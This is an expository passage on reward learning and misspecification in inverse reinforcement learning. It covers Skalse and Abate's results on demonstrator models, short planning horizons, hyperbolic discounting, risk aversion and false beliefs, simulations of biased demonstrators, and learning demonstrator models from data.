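When the learner needs the whole policy ordering, the Boltzmann-rational model tolerates only a wrong β and the maximum-causal-entropy model only a wrong α. In both cases, changing the parameter has the same effect on behaviour as multiplying the reward by a positive number. Skalse and Abate ask whether this is a coincidence between two similar formulas or should be expected of other models. They prove part of the answer and rely on a judgement about which models are natural for the rest.

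### Why the scale of the reward matters

Suppose a demonstrator model is continuous, so that a small change in the reward makes only a small change in the policy. Suppose also that multiplying the reward by a positive number never changes the policy. If we scale any reward down towards zero, the policy stays the same, so by continuity it must equal the policy for a reward of zero. The model therefore returns the same policy whatever the person wants, and a learner can infer nothing about the reward from it.

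The earlier model that sets β to 1 divided by the largest gap avoids this only because it is discontinuous. The best action stays 2.72 times as likely as the worst until the difference in reward reaches zero.

Skalse and Abate also prove that a continuous model cannot both produce every fully random policy and give two rewards the same policy exactly when they are order-equivalent. Counting dimensions suggests why. In a world with 10 states and 4 actions, a policy has 30 free numbers. A reward also has 30 once we remove shaping and redistribution, but removing scale leaves only 29. The previous result implies this one, even for models that cannot produce every fully random policy. A model that matched the policy ordering exactly would be unaffected by scaling the reward, so it would be constant and would give the same policy to rewards with different orderings.

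We saw earlier that a sufficient model tolerates no errors only if it groups rewards exactly as the purpose does. So every continuous model that is sufficient for the policy ordering tolerates some error, as long as there are at least two actions. Some of this tolerance must involve scale. If the policy stayed the same as a reward shrank to zero, the model would produce the same policy for that reward as for the zero reward, under which all policies tie.

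The proofs do not show that a model responds to scale everywhere. Consider a Boltzmann-rational person whose β is 1 when the largest gap is at most 1, and 1 divided by the largest gap when it is larger. This person becomes more reliable as the stakes rise, but never takes the best action more than about 2.72 times as often as the worst. The model is continuous and sufficient, and it tolerates someone who needs twice the stakes to reach the same ceiling. It does not tolerate anyone with a constant β, because such a person exceeds that ratio at high enough stakes. Skalse and Abate consider models that respond to scale only near zero somewhat unnatural, though a ceiling on human reliability does not seem far-fetched.

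The proofs also allow models whose predictions change under shaping or redistribution. Skalse and Abate argue that a natural model's predictions would not change, since redistribution leaves every policy's expected return unchanged and shaping shifts all returns equally. They limit the shaping argument to people who discount exponentially, which is an important restriction.

Where both assumptions hold, the pattern extends beyond the softmax formula. Suppose there are two actions in each state, and the person misjudges each optimal action value by a normally distributed amount with spread σ. The probability of a mistake then depends only on the gap between the two values divided by σ, and this ratio can be calculated exactly from that probability. By the composition rule, if a learner with this model needs the policy ordering, it tolerates a wrong σ but no other error.

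### A recipe, applied to a short planning horizon

In their first paper on misspecification, Skalse and Abate describe how to classify a new model. With the sufficiency check written out, the steps are:

1. Choose what the reward is for, and group together the rewards that serve this purpose equally well.
2. Check that the model is sufficient, meaning that it never gives the same policy to rewards from different groups.
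3. Find every way of altering rewards that keeps each one in its group.
4. Apply each alteration before the model. The results, apart from the model itself, are exactly the demonstrators it tolerates.

Let us try this on someone whose plans cover only two steps. The person adds the reward of the current step to the best expected reward available at the next, ignores everything later, and plans again at each step. If r(s, a) is the expected immediate reward, the two-step value is

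Q₂(s, a) = r(s, a) + E[ maxₐ′ r(s′, a′) ]

The person takes each action with probability proportional to exp(β Q₂(s, a)).

This model can produce every fully random policy π. We give the most frequent action in each state a reward of 0, and every other action a reward of

( log π(a | s) − maxₐ′ log π(a′ | s) ) / β

No reward is positive and a reward of 0 is always available, so the best possible future is worth 0. The two-step value of each action is therefore its immediate reward, and the softmax formula returns π. The same reward works for a horizon of two hundred steps or for exponential discounting. So if we don't restrict the reward, we can't tell from behaviour in one environment how far ahead somebody plans.

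Suppose first that we want to know which actions are best over the person's own two-step horizon. The model is sufficient because these are the demonstrator's most frequent actions. We can change the reward in any way that keeps these actions best. Composing these changes with the model gives every fully random demonstrator whose most frequent actions are the best over two steps. This is the Boltzmann-rational result with Q₂ in place of Q∗. If we also need the relative sizes of the two-step gaps, the only harmless error is again a wrong β.

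Now suppose we want the best policy over the long run, with γ = 0.9. A school leaver can take a quick job, which gives a reward of 1 and then nothing more, or enrol on a course. The course and the year of training after it give no reward, but they lead to a profession. There the person can work carefully for a reward of W or carelessly for W − 1, after which all rewards are zero.

At the first choice, the person looks only as far as the year of training, so they compare 1 with 0. With β = 1, they take the job 73 per cent of the time, whatever W is. They also work carefully 73 per cent of the time, because careful work is always worth 1 more than careless work. But the course is worth 0.81W in the long run, so it is the better choice when W is above 1.23. The person behaves the same way for W = 0 and W = 10, so the recipe cannot get past the second step.

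A learner that wrongly assumes Boltzmann rationality with γ = 0.9, but knows the rewards of the job, the course and the training, would infer that W is 0 and recommend the job, even if W were 10. A learner with the correct model would at least include both values of W among the rewards that fit the behaviour. No other model would help, because no wrong model can succeed when the correct one is insufficient.

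### Hyperbolic discounting

A person who discounts hyperbolically gives a reward t steps away the weight 1/(1 + kt). Such a person can change their mind merely because time has passed, which only exponential discounting rules out. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives the example of a gym membership. Buying it gives a reward of −1, exercising gives −16, and enjoying the benefits afterwards gives 30. With k = 1, the whole plan is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1 at the start, so it looks better than going home, which is worth 0. Once the person has paid, exercising is worth −16 + 15 = −1, so going home looks better.

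The person's behaviour depends on how they handle this conflict. A "resolute" person sticks to the original plan and exercises. A "naïve" person buys the membership, expecting to exercise, and then goes home. A "sophisticated" person foresees this and doesn't buy the membership. Skalse and Abate turn each type into a noisy model by applying the softmax formula to the corresponding action values. With exponential discounting, all three types reduce to an optimal demonstrator.

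The naïve model leaves a person's rewards far more ambiguous than the ordinary Boltzmann-rational model does. For a given person, we can construct a second one who has very different rewards but behaves in exactly the same way.

| | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for buying the membership | −1 | 1 |
| Reward for exercising | −16 | −1 |
| Reward for the benefits | 30 | 0 |
| Value of buying, seen from the start | 1 | 1 |
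| Value of exercising, seen from the gym | −1 | −1 |
| Value of exercising from the gym with γ = 0.9 | 11 | −1 |

With β = 1, both buy the membership 73 per cent of the time and exercise 27 per cent of the time when they have one. The first would benefit greatly in the long run from exercising more. The second likes buying memberships but dislikes exercise and gets no benefit from it. An observer cannot even infer from their behaviour what they intended when they paid, since the first planned to exercise and the second planned to go home.

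Skalse and Abate prove that this problem is general in environments that always end within a fixed number of steps and in which actions affect the next state. For every true reward, there is another that produces the same behaviour but has different optimal policies under exponential discounting with γ. The only exception is when the weight of the next step, relative to the present one, equals γ. In the gym that ratio is one half. The theorem covers the naïve, sophisticated and resolute models with any discount function, including a short planning horizon.

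Under the naïve and sophisticated models, two rewards produce the same policy if and only if their action values differ by an amount that depends only on the state. This resembles potential shaping, but there is no simple formula for the altered reward, so it has to be constructed by working backwards from the end. The exact ambiguity of the resolute model remains open, partly because a resolute person may act differently in the same state at different times. Hyperbolic weights add up to infinity, so the analysis is restricted to environments that end.

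Skalse and Abate leave for later work the case where the learner assumes the wrong discount function, but their results already answer part of the question. When a hyperbolic demonstrator's behaviour is too ambiguous to determine the best long-run policies, the learner cannot reliably infer them under any assumed model, even the correct one.

### Risk aversion and false beliefs

*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) includes simulated people who feel a gain of r as log(1 + r) and a loss of r as −c log(1 + r), where c sets how much they dislike losses. If such a person is otherwise Boltzmann-rational, the composition rule implies that a Boltzmann-rational learner infers the felt rewards instead of the actual ones.

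Suppose a safe option gives 1.2, and a gamble gives 3 or nothing with equal probability. The gamble is better on average, at 1.5, but it feels worse to the demonstrator, at 0.69 against 0.79 for the safe option. The learner therefore prefers the safe option. Modelling the distortion correctly does not solve the problem, because a gamble that always gives 1 also feels like 0.69. The learner cannot distinguish the two gambles from the demonstrator's behaviour, even though the first is better on average than the safe option and the second is worse.

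All of this assumes that the distortion is a mistake. If the felt rewards are what matter to the person, the learner has inferred the right rewards. Skalse and Abate's analysis does not yet cover prospect theory, the best-known account of how people treat gains and losses, but they name it as an extension.

False beliefs cause a similar difficulty. In the earlier bus example, one passenger had a reward of 1 for arriving on time and 0 for arriving late, while the other had rewards of 0.5 and 2. Suppose both believe that the bus is on time for 80 per cent of trips, when the true figure is 50 per cent. Each thinks the bus is worth 0.8, but it is really worth 0.5 to the first and 1.25 to the second. If walking is worth 1, both will walk, although the second should take the bus. A learner that knows exactly what they believe still cannot tell them apart.

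*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) studies the opposite case, in which observers know an agent's goal but not its beliefs. In its example, an AI system chooses between two treatments, A and B. Observers know how often each treatment succeeds, both overall and at each level of blood pressure, and the system's beliefs about these frequencies are correct. Treatment A succeeds in 40 per cent of patients and B in 60 per cent, so the system prefers B.

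Bellot and colleagues consider what the agent would choose for patients whose blood pressure a second drug has fixed at one level. They give two sets of beliefs that fit all the observations. Under one, B would succeed in 80 per cent of these patients and A in 20 per cent. Under the other, B would succeed in 40 per cent and A in 80 per cent. The data show how patients who naturally have that blood pressure respond, but not how other patients would respond once the drug had brought them to it.

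Bellot and colleagues derive an exact condition for when observers can rule out at least one decision in advance. It is easier to meet when the new situation was common in the data. The condition fails here because B's advantage under the system's beliefs could be anywhere from −40 to 80 percentage points. Their analysis assumes that the agent chooses optimally given its beliefs. In inverse reinforcement learning, the goal is also unknown, which can only make prediction harder.

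### When biased behaviour is more informative

The simulations by Chan and colleagues seem to support the opposite conclusion. They changed the recursion for optimal values one part at a time to produce eight kinds of bias, including random mistakes, optimism, loss aversion, hyperbolic discounting and two forms of short-sightedness. They generated 20 random worlds, each with 10 states and two actions, and rewarded only the transitions out of three of the states. The reward for leaving each of these states could take four values, so the learner had 64 candidate reward functions. It observed 3, 15 or 30 steps of behaviour and computed the exact probability of each candidate.

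When the learner knew the bias and had enough data, every kind of bias except loss aversion had at least one setting that led to better inferences than perfectly rational behaviour. With 30 steps, a strong form of optimism led to the best inferences. Treating all the possible outcomes of an action as almost equally likely came second, and Boltzmann-rational behaviour with β = 10 came third.

In one of their driving examples, a rational driver behaves the same way whether or not they like speed, because overtaking would not be worthwhile in either case. A short-sighted driver who likes speed starts to overtake, which reveals the preference. The theorems also show that noise can help, since a Boltzmann-rational policy reveals how much better one action is than another, while an optimal policy does not.

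Short-sighted behaviour can be informative in the simulations even though it is too ambiguous under the theorems, probably mainly because the simulations consider only 64 candidate rewards. The theorems allow any reward, so there is always another one that fits the behaviour, but a short list may not contain it. For instance, if we knew that careless work in the profession gives a reward of 0, we could infer from the school leaver's behaviour that W is 1. The simulations also compare biased people with rational ones, whose optimal behaviour is itself very ambiguous, and they do not test whether the inferred reward orders all policies correctly.

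When the learner instead treated biased people as rational but noisy, its inferences could be worse than if it had ignored their behaviour. With 64 equally likely candidate rewards, this means the learner typically gave the true reward a probability below 1 in 64 and became confident in something false. Chan and colleagues also found evidence that a learner that assumes the right kind of bias but the wrong strength does better than one that assumes noisy rationality. No theorem guarantees this in general, but the finding suggests that a roughly correct model can be worth having when there are few plausible rewards.

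### Learning the demonstrator model from data

We could try to learn a model of human behaviour instead of choosing one by hand. Skalse and Abate report that Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) studied learners that infer the model and the reward together from a single stream of behaviour, and proved several impossibility theorems. A learner that prefers the simplest combination of model and reward always faces degenerate solutions, which fit the behaviour but fail to recover what the person wants.

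The three-action world shows how easily such solutions arise. Suppose somebody takes the actions 66.5, 24.5 and 9.0 per cent of the time. Any of these explanations fits:

- The person has reward (1, 0.5, 0) and β = 2.
- The person has reward (−1, −0.5, 0) and β = −2, so they tend to choose what they like least.
- The person would behave this way whatever they wanted, so the reward could be anything.

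More data of the same kind would not distinguish between these explanations. Simplicity does not clearly favour the first either, because the second differs from it only by minus signs and the third does not need a reward.

Shah and others (2019) instead tested learning the demonstrator model and the reward in separate steps and, according to Skalse and Abate, found significant practical challenges. In principle, separating the steps can avoid the problem above if the first step uses information that behaviour alone does not provide. Ghosal and colleagues did this on a small scale by estimating β from tasks with known rewards. If we know the true reward is (1, 0.5, 0), only the first and third explanations remain, and a second task with a different known reward would test the third.

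The results on tolerance indicate which parts of the model are worth learning. To order policies, a learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality must correctly model how β varies between states, but not its overall level. To find the optimal policies, it only needs to be right that people take the best actions most often.

Even a perfectly learned model would not let us tell the two gym members apart, because they behave identically under the correct model. Skalse and Abate suggest combining inverse reinforcement learning with other sources of data. Here, we could ask both people how much they would value the benefits of exercise if they could get them without going to the gym.
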